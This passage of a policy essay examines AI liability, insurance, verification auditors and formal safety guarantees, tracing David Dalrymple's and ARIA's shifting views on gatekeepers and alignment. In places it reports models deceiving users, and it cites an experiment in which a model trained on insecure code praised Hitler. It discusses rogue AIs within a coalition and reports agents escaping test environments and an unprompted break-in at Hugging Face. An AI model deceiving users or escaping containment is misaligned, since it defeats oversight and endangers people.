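Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from the audited AI, so it doesn't give the developer a safe harbour. Audits are voluntary, and failing to meet a standard doesn't by itself make anyone liable. By 2028, a state agency must set criteria for recognising expert auditors, called independent verification organisations. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) reports that the governor has since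 moved some of the deadlines forward by about a year.

The act neither requires nor favours proofs. Each verification organisation proposes its own methods, so one could specialise in checking proofs while another could offer a cheaper set of tests. Developers may pay the organisation that assesses them as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The committee's worry about lax certifiers therefore still applies, though a lax certificate now helps a developer much less in court.

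Other proposed safe harbours would require even less than testing. The RISE Act, a bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their AI. In return, developers would have to publish documents about how the model works and what it is meant to do.

Even a safe harbour reserved for proofs could reduce the developer's incentive to choose its assumptions and specification carefully, because lawsuits over proven software would concern false assumptions and harms outside the specification, as with the patient's kidneys. A better rule would accept the certificate as showing that the software meets its specification, and leave everything else to the court.

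### Defective software in Europe and America

The European Union has extended strict liability to software. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put its revised Product Liability Directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Software, including AI used over the internet, counts as a product, but free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. If the technology's complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume one that the evidence makes likely.

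Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A proof helps the developer only if it covers what people were entitled to expect. The directive doesn't cover some of the losses in a catastrophe, such as damage to property that people use only for business. It allows no cap on damages, but a developer that goes bankrupt may not be able to pay them in full.

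The directive gives developers a defence against liability if the scientific and technical knowledge available while they controlled the product didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. Countries may exclude this defence for some kinds of product. A proof that relied on accepted physics could support the defence if the physics later turned out to be wrong. If an existing verifier could have found the defect, the defence would probably fail, even if the developer had never used that verifier. Better verification tools would therefore make the defence harder to use.

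The defence may not help much with language models, because it is widely known that they can fail unpredictably. In 1995, Germany's highest civil court refused it to a mineral water producer after a bottle exploded and injured a child. The industry knew that bottles could have dangerous hairline cracks, even if it could not detect every one. A developer that knows its model has undiscovered weaknesses is in a similar position, although a court might not accept the comparison.

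The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. It would have helped people sue over carelessness. Courts could have ordered developers to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presumed that a developer's fault had caused the AI's output.

American courts are still deciding whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims against Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who also killed himself, sued OpenAI in August 2025 for defective design and negligence. A month later, senators from both parties introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would create a federal right to sue over defective AI.

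California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have independent child safety audits and protocols for conversations about self-harm. Companies that don't comply risk significant civil liability, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026). This doesn't create demand for proofs, because nobody can formally specify how a chatbot should talk to a teenager in distress. Instead, the risk of liability gives developers a reason to pay for age checks, monitoring and better tests.

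### What insurers will pay for

According to Trout and colleagues, most insurance for AI risk still comes from policies that don't mention AI. Insurers have begun to exclude that risk, and since January 2026 American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies. A few specialised insurers sell cover for AI failures, with limits of up to $50 million. The highest limit is one 20,000th of the trillion-dollar loss, so compulsory insurance for such a catastrophe would require a market that doesn't exist yet.

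*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists criteria for an insurable risk, including that losses happen by chance, that insurers can assess their probability and size, and that the maximum loss is limited. A sound bound on the probability of harm would help with the second criterion but not the third. If thousands of customers rely on the same model, one false assumption behind the bound could produce thousands of claims at once. Three companies supply over 80% of the models that businesses use, and Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses that originate in those models for now. An insurer that takes this advice has no reason to reward a proof about the model, because it wouldn't pay for the model's failures.

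Insurance might still reward proofs about the software around the model. Trout and colleagues recommend lower premiums for better safeguards. One of their examples is CaMeL, a defence against instructions that attackers hide in the documents an AI agent reads. It separates the data from the user's commands, which gives a firm guarantee against certain attacks, whereas a clever attacker may get past an ordinary filter. But the existing discounts they cite come from other kinds of insurance. Good security can cut cyber insurance premiums by up to 25%, and nuclear premiums can differ by up to about 40% depending on engineers' safety reports.

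At these rates, a company that pays $1 million a year for AI insurance could save $250,000 to $400,000. That might pay for a proof about a small gatekeeper, especially if an AI writes it, but not for anything like the 20 person-years that the seL4 proof took. Insurers are also easier to persuade with tests than with proofs. AIUC-1, one of the standards that Trout and colleagues compare, requires systems to reach set scores in quarterly tests. Their report discloses that its lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the company that maintains AIUC-1.

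Insurance can make developers less careful, because the insurer pays for their accidents. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers reduce harm only if their inspections, conditions and prices more than make up for this. Insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged superficial compliance. He recommends compulsory insurance only for catastrophic risks, preferably from a specialised insurer that the developers own together. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through its own insurance company, because it would then be judging its own safety.

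### The nuclear bargain

The United States has had compulsory insurance for nuclear accidents since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The owner of a large reactor must buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large reactors contribute, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion, and they owe nothing beyond that. In return, they give up most of their legal defences after a serious accident, so victims don't have to prove carelessness.

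Copying that limit would make the trillion-dollar problem worse, because the developer's expected liability would fall from $100 million to $16 million. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) therefore proposes strict liability with a limit well above what the developer could pay, combined with compulsory insurance. If the limit were $300 billion and insurers covered the part the developer couldn't pay, the developer's expected cost would rise to $300 million, before the insurers' own costs. That would be just enough to justify the $300 million proof in the earlier example. But insurers would have to cover $200 billion, which is 4,000 times the highest limit they now offer for AI.

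Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI because it leaves the public to bear the largest losses. He argues that this was tolerable for reactors because regulators knew how to make them safe, whereas nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. This is a strong objection to limiting liability, but it also weakens his case for relying mainly on liability. Reactor owners had to analyse possible accidents to get a licence, and insurance supplemented that requirement.

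If developers couldn't release a model without insurance, the insurance could take over part of a licence's role, with the insurer deciding what evidence of safety was good enough. The insurer would have no reason to insist on a proof if it could make more money by accepting tests and charging a higher premium. It would also have no financial reason to treat a trillion-dollar accident as worse than a $50 million one if the policy limited its payout to $50 million.

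Liability alone can therefore create demand for proofs about components such as the pump's gatekeeper, where people can specify the harm, the company can pay for it, and the proof costs less than the accidents. It can't create that demand for catastrophes, because the developer doesn't bear most of the loss and can usually buy cheaper evidence. A government would have to forbid release without a guarantee in those cases. Liability would still help alongside such a rule, because a developer that has to pay when an assumption turns out to be false has a reason to check it before giving the regulator a proof.

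## How have researchers' views shifted, and why?

If developers won't obtain guarantees against catastrophe voluntarily, governments have to require them. Because an escaped AI can cross borders, several governments would probably have to act together. In 2022, David Dalrymple developed a detailed plan that relied on such cooperation. By 2026, he thought an agreement to slow AI development was infeasible and the danger was much smaller than he had once believed.

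His change of mind is the best documented, but it may not be typical. No survey of AI researchers seems to have asked whether they expect or want formal guarantees, so the record consists of individuals' public statements. People who change their minds also attract more attention than people who don't.

### The plan of 2022

Dalrymple, who posts online as davidad, published *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* in December 2022. The name comes from Drexler's *The Open Agency Model*, which proposes dividing consequential work among people and many AI systems instead of handing it to a single agent. Dalrymple wanted an AI powerful enough to end the period in which somebody might build a catastrophically dangerous one, without causing a catastrophe itself. Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, explained in April 2023 how he meant to do this:

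1. AI models turn scientific knowledge into one huge world model, which people check line by line.
2. Countries, companies or other groups state what they want and what they can't accept, and AI models help them write this in the world model's formal language.
3. Software trains strategies inside the world model, and a verifier proves limits on how likely each is to do something forbidden.
4. A bargaining calculation picks a strategy that nobody could change in one group's favour without making another group worse off.
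5. The groups decide together whether to use it. It runs for a limited time, after which they can start again.

The plan would work only if people could build and understand such a world model and train a capable planner to stop at a deadline, and if a verifier could check the planner against the model. A fairly short list of prohibitions would also have to be enough to keep humanity alive. Dalrymple argued for this last assumption by analogy with hearing, which can be protected by keeping sound below 80 decibels, without any understanding of music. He proposed forbidding the AI to cross boundaries such as the one around a person's body. Such a rule could protect people from violence and pandemics, but probably not from cancer, which grows inside the boundary.

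In 2022 Dalrymple expected the plan to take five to ten years. He recalls that Connor Leahy, then head of the AI safety company Conjecture, called it hopeless and said it would take 30 to 60 years. Dalrymple also thought the world model would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

Kolly and Segerie expected the politics to be at least as hard. The leading developers would have to stop building larger models for a year or more while the work went on. Dalrymple's roadmap had them commit to the plan by 2028 and join an international consortium by 2029. One step towards this was a public position paper signed by famous researchers.

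Bengio, Russell, Tegmark, Omohundro and Ammann all signed *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* in May 2024, as did Clark Barrett, who had helped develop the network verifier Reluplex. They could agree partly because the paper left so much open, including how detailed a world model has to be and who would enforce the requirement. The group had never agreed on Dalrymple's original plan, and signing the paper didn't commit anyone to his schedule or to building one AI that ends the dangerous period.

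About two years after the plan appeared, one of the two people who had explained it reviewed its progress. He found that the political side was roughly on schedule, since Dalrymple had government funding and his famous names, but that the technical side was behind. ARIA had hired a large team of mathematicians, but nobody had built even a small working example, such as a verified AI playing a video game. This was his main reason for not recommending such approaches to policymakers. He also thought international coordination was a bigger obstacle than he had realised, and that the plan probably wouldn't be ready in time. He still admired the plan, so his doubts carry more weight than those of another reviewer, who had been sceptical from the start and found it implausible that anyone could prove even a robot factory safe this way.

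### How ARIA changed course

ARIA launched its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build a consensus to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. The programme had separate strands for tools, machine learning and applications.

In November 2025, ARIA announced that it had cancelled the next phase of the machine-learning strand, shortly before applications closed. That phase would have funded a dedicated team to develop AI that could use the programme's tools. Dalrymple thought he would probably select none of the applicants, because he expected general-purpose models to soon have many of the same abilities anyway. Each of the last four or five frontier models had exceeded his expectations, and METR's measurements showed the same trend. The £18 million set aside for training models went to the tools instead.

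Early in 2026, the programme also dropped a planned funding round for applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. It had wanted to demonstrate a safer alternative to selling open-ended access to a chatbot. This made sense as long as companies might keep the most dangerous models from the public, because a safe way of using AI gives little protection against people who can choose an unsafe one. But Ammann's programme concluded from the pace of AI progress that companies would not keep those models from the public. Dalrymple had already favoured information technology for the more practical reason that researchers find out much sooner whether something works.

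Ammann set out the new strategy in May 2026. She wrote that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, and that the programme would therefore try to make society more resilient. Her claim is weaker than Dalrymple's, since "less likely" doesn't mean infeasible.

Views changed because gatekeepers require universal cooperation. They protect the public only if every sufficiently dangerous AI sits behind one, so a single country or company can defeat the plan by refusing. A verified firewall protects its owner even if nobody else has one, but only against attacks that go through it. An AI could still help someone make a pathogen. In January 2026, Krueger argued in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* that other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. He wasn't writing about ARIA, and verified infrastructure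 might make extinction less likely by closing off some routes to it. Still, for someone who wanted gatekeepers because they would cover every route, better firewalls are not a substitute.

Dalrymple handed the programme over to Ammann that spring, after almost three years as director. Programme directors typically serve three years, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026), so the handover does not by itself suggest that he had lost faith in the work. He stayed on as a technical adviser.

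Ammann still pursues guarantees. In her profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, she describes her work as building the foundations for claims about AI systems that others can verify independently. She also hasn't adopted Dalrymple's optimism about alignment. Her strategy lists as open questions whether alignment methods will keep working as AI becomes more capable, and whether ARIA should assume that people can still steer frontier models through 2030. The answers matter even though nobody has to trust the AI that writes a proof, because an uncooperative AI would produce fewer useful proofs.

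### What Dalrymple now believes

In a mid-2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple separated the technical question from the political one. He still thinks people could make a good safety case for narrow uses of AI, where they can reliably audit what counts as a hazard. He even thinks they could build a container that would hold a superintelligence for another 20 or 30 years. But in 2022 he estimated that the method would be finished between 2027 and 2032, and he says it would have to be ready now to serve as a main defence.

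Dalrymple no longer expects the major powers to agree to slow down, and his first reason is China's effort to make its own advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Reuters reported at the end of 2025 that China had a large project to develop replacements for those machines. Dalrymple argues that the project rules out an agreement even if it eventually fails, because Chinese leaders have enough reason to believe it will succeed. A country that expects to catch up has little reason to accept limits while it is behind. If the project succeeded, it would also undermine plans to enforce a treaty by tracking chips, which rely on there being very few manufacturers.

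His second reason is that governments and companies don't believe the danger is very high, and have worried less since about 2024. Some would rather race than have everybody slow down. He says an agreement would be easy if everyone believed the risk of catastrophe was 50% or more. His political forecast therefore depends on what people think about alignment, and a slowdown becomes harder as he persuades more people that AI is turning out well.

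He does think the United States and China could agree to restrict misuse, for example by offering the most capable models only to vetted organisations, while still competing militarily and economically. He also thinks a large enough warning, of a different kind from misuse, could revive the idea of stopping, though he considers this unlikely.

According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, in January 2026 he lowered his probability that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if nobody makes further progress on alignment. By the time of the interview, he put the chance of disaster below 5%.

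This was partly a return to an older view. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, written with Vals, davidad recalls that around 2012 he wasn't worried, because he expected very intelligent machines to be drawn to good values. Then Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players, and its successor AlphaGo Zero became even stronger without learning from any human games. This convinced him that a machine could become a brilliant strategist without learning anything about right and wrong. Language models changed his mind again because they learn from human writing before anyone trains them to pursue goals.

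As evidence, Dalrymple cites an experiment in which a model trained on insecure code began to praise Hitler when asked about politicians. He infers that models represent good and evil as opposite ends of one scale, so that rewarding any kind of good behaviour makes the model better in general. Rewarding a model only for passing tests would make it worse in general, which is how he explains why OpenAI's o3 often lies. He expects companies to avoid such training because customers don't want a model that lies to them.

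The experiment is good evidence that bad behaviour can spread from one kind of task to another, but much weaker evidence that good behaviour will last once a model is more capable than the people supervising it. The commercial argument has a similar weakness, because customers notice a model that lies every day but not one that would betray them once in a million tasks.

Most of Dalrymple's confidence comes from his own conversations with models. He questions each new model to find out whether it is becoming wise. He thought the answer was no for every model up to o3, then began to see progress in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Two later versions of Opus seemed worse to him, and Claude Fable 5 seemed a recovery. Unlike a proof certificate, this evidence can't be transferred to anyone else, as he says himself.

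In January 2026 Dalrymple (davidad) defended his view in *Dialogue*, a written debate with Gabriel Alfour, one of Conjecture's founders. Dalrymple argued that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, models had grasped what it means to be good, beyond merely reflecting human opinions. Alfour replied that neither people nor models have discovered what it means to be good. Models contradict themselves when someone rewords a question, and he thinks their answers reflect the psychology of the person asking. He also argued that long conversations with a model change a person's judgment, so the person becomes a less reliable witness while gathering more evidence.

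Dalrymple conceded that models often still try to deceive their users. He also said that talking to the models had restored his confidence, and that he would once have found this very suspicious. Alfour has the stronger argument on policy. Dalrymple may be right about the models, but a regulator can't base a decision on an impression that only Dalrymple can have. Vendrov, who regards Dalrymple as one of the people who understand the risk best, found his recent writing strange and thought it deserved more discussion.

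The low estimate also depends on what counts as a disaster. Dalrymple doesn't want recognisably human institutions to keep control of the distant future, and thinks aiming for this is a mistake. Someone who shared all his predictions but considered permanent loss of human control a disaster would give a much higher estimate.

Dalrymple still sees a use for proofs. He expects some AIs to go rogue and hopes that the well-behaved ones will join forces against them, which would require them to be able to prove things to each other. As an example, he takes a coalition of 20 AIs that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of turning against the group. If they fail independently, the chance that a majority does so on the same day is about 2 in 10²⁸. But if they are copies of one model and the same message can corrupt them all, the chance could be as high as 1 in 1,000, or about once every three years.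 He thinks that giving the AIs different instructions would probably make them different enough, and would also like them to come from several developers. But Butler and Finelli rejected the same assumption of independence for flight software.

### Who else has moved?

| Person | Position up to 2024 | Latest position | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple | Guarantees and an international agreement can prevent catastrophe | Guarantees are feasible for narrow uses, but too late as the main defence (mid-2026) | Large on politics and alignment, small on feasibility |
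| Ammann | Co-wrote the 2024 paper | Consensus on gatekeepers is less likely, so verify infrastructure first (May 2026) | On politics |
| Bengio | Co-wrote the 2024 paper and proposed a probabilistic guardrail | Bound the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor (July 2026) | Of method, not of aim |
| Russell | Co-wrote the 2024 paper and proposed banning some agents | Safe AI is possible, but only with regulation (December 2025) | None visible |
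| Tegmark | Proofs are the only path to controllable AGI | AI should write programs together with their proofs (2025) | Of emphasis |
| Omohundro | The same as Tegmark | Proofs should protect infrastructure from AI attacks (reply to Dickson) | Of emphasis |
| Fisher | Led HACMS, the US military's project on verified software | Heads ARIA, which wants AI to do such work faster (2026) | None visible |
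| Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds | Proofs about the physical world are mostly out of reach | No published change | None visible |

Dalrymple is the only contributor to the 2024 paper known to have reversed himself on whether AI is likely to end in catastrophe. According to Transformer, Russell said in December 2025 that companies would need to make their systems millions of times safer to bring the risk down to what people accept from nuclear reactors or asteroids, and that they won't do so without regulation. He and Dalrymple agree that safe AI is technically possible, but they draw nearly opposite conclusions because Russell is saying what governments should do and Dalrymple is predicting what they will do.

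Researchers who work on software verification had less reason to change their minds. Amazon, where Byron Cook works on formal methods, has proved that one customer's programs can't break out of their container and affect another's. Such a proof is useful whether or not China signs a treaty or language models turn out to be wise. ARIA's programme has shifted closer to what Fisher and Cook were already doing.

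Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds could claim some support from the same shift, since ARIA's first applications are now in software, where both always expected proofs to be useful. But ARIA gave other reasons for the move and still plans to extend its tools to power grids and medical devices, so it hasn't conceded their point about the physical world.

Outside this group, researchers disagree about whether alignment is going well. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative work on alignment. He argues that developers can now learn from repeated failures, whereas people used to fear that developers would have to succeed on the first attempt. Ryan Greenblatt has found that methods for supervising AI with other AI work better than he expected.

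But Greenblatt also expects many of these methods to fail once models are far more capable than people. Transformer quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, saying the field is still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. His colleague Evan Hubinger agrees that the most important problem, overseeing systems smarter than humans, remains untested. Both have a strong commercial interest in alignment going well, so their caution carries more weight than optimism would.

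### What caused the shift?

Faster AI progress made some guarantees more feasible but left less time to produce them. ARIA could cancel its machine-learning strand because it expected models built by others to do that work. However, those models may become dangerous before anyone has a suitable world model or specification, even if Dalrymple's estimate of five to ten years is right. AI can speed up proofs more than it can speed up the measurements and political decisions that world models and specifications depend on.

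Proofs are becoming easier to produce, which mainly makes formal safety guarantees more feasible. In his reply to Dickson, Omohundro passed on a forecast that AI would prove theorems at a human PhD level by 2026, and predicted that many safety applications would follow. The mathematical results of 2026 largely bear out the forecast, but the applications have been slower to arrive because AI is still worse at verifying programs than at proving theorems. Easier proofs may also make governments and companies a little more willing to require them, but they don't address the objection that nobody can define harm.

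People's beliefs about alignment affect how much they want guarantees, probably more than they should, but don't affect whether anyone can supply them. If the chance of extinction were 5% spread over 50 years, the annual risk would be about one in 1,000, a thousand times the ceiling of one catastrophe in a million years in the earlier example. Dalrymple himself called a risk of 5–8% unacceptable. His estimate is a reason to be less alarmed, but anyone who wanted AI to be as safe as a nuclear plant would still want much stronger evidence.

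In 2026, AI agents escaped from test environments, which showed that developers were running capable agents in containers that weren't good enough. This makes it harder to trust developers to build better ones voluntarily. Nobody had formally verified those environments, so the escapes don't show that a verified container would fail.

The break-in at Hugging Face also resembles the kind of warning Dalrymple said could change the politics, because nobody had directed the agent to attack. In the following months, politicians proposed powers to block unsafe models, OpenAI called for capability thresholds, and the United States and China agreed to talk. But the White House accord is voluntary, and neither country has agreed to slow down. Dalrymple's forecast has held so far, although support for binding rules has grown since he made it.

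China's chip project and Trump's opposition to regulation affect governments' willingness to act, but not the theorems or error bounds. A supporter who gave up on guarantees for these reasons would have to reconsider if China and the United States agreed to inspect each other's data centres. Such an agreement wouldn't answer Dickson's objection, because inspectors can't supply the missing model of the human body.
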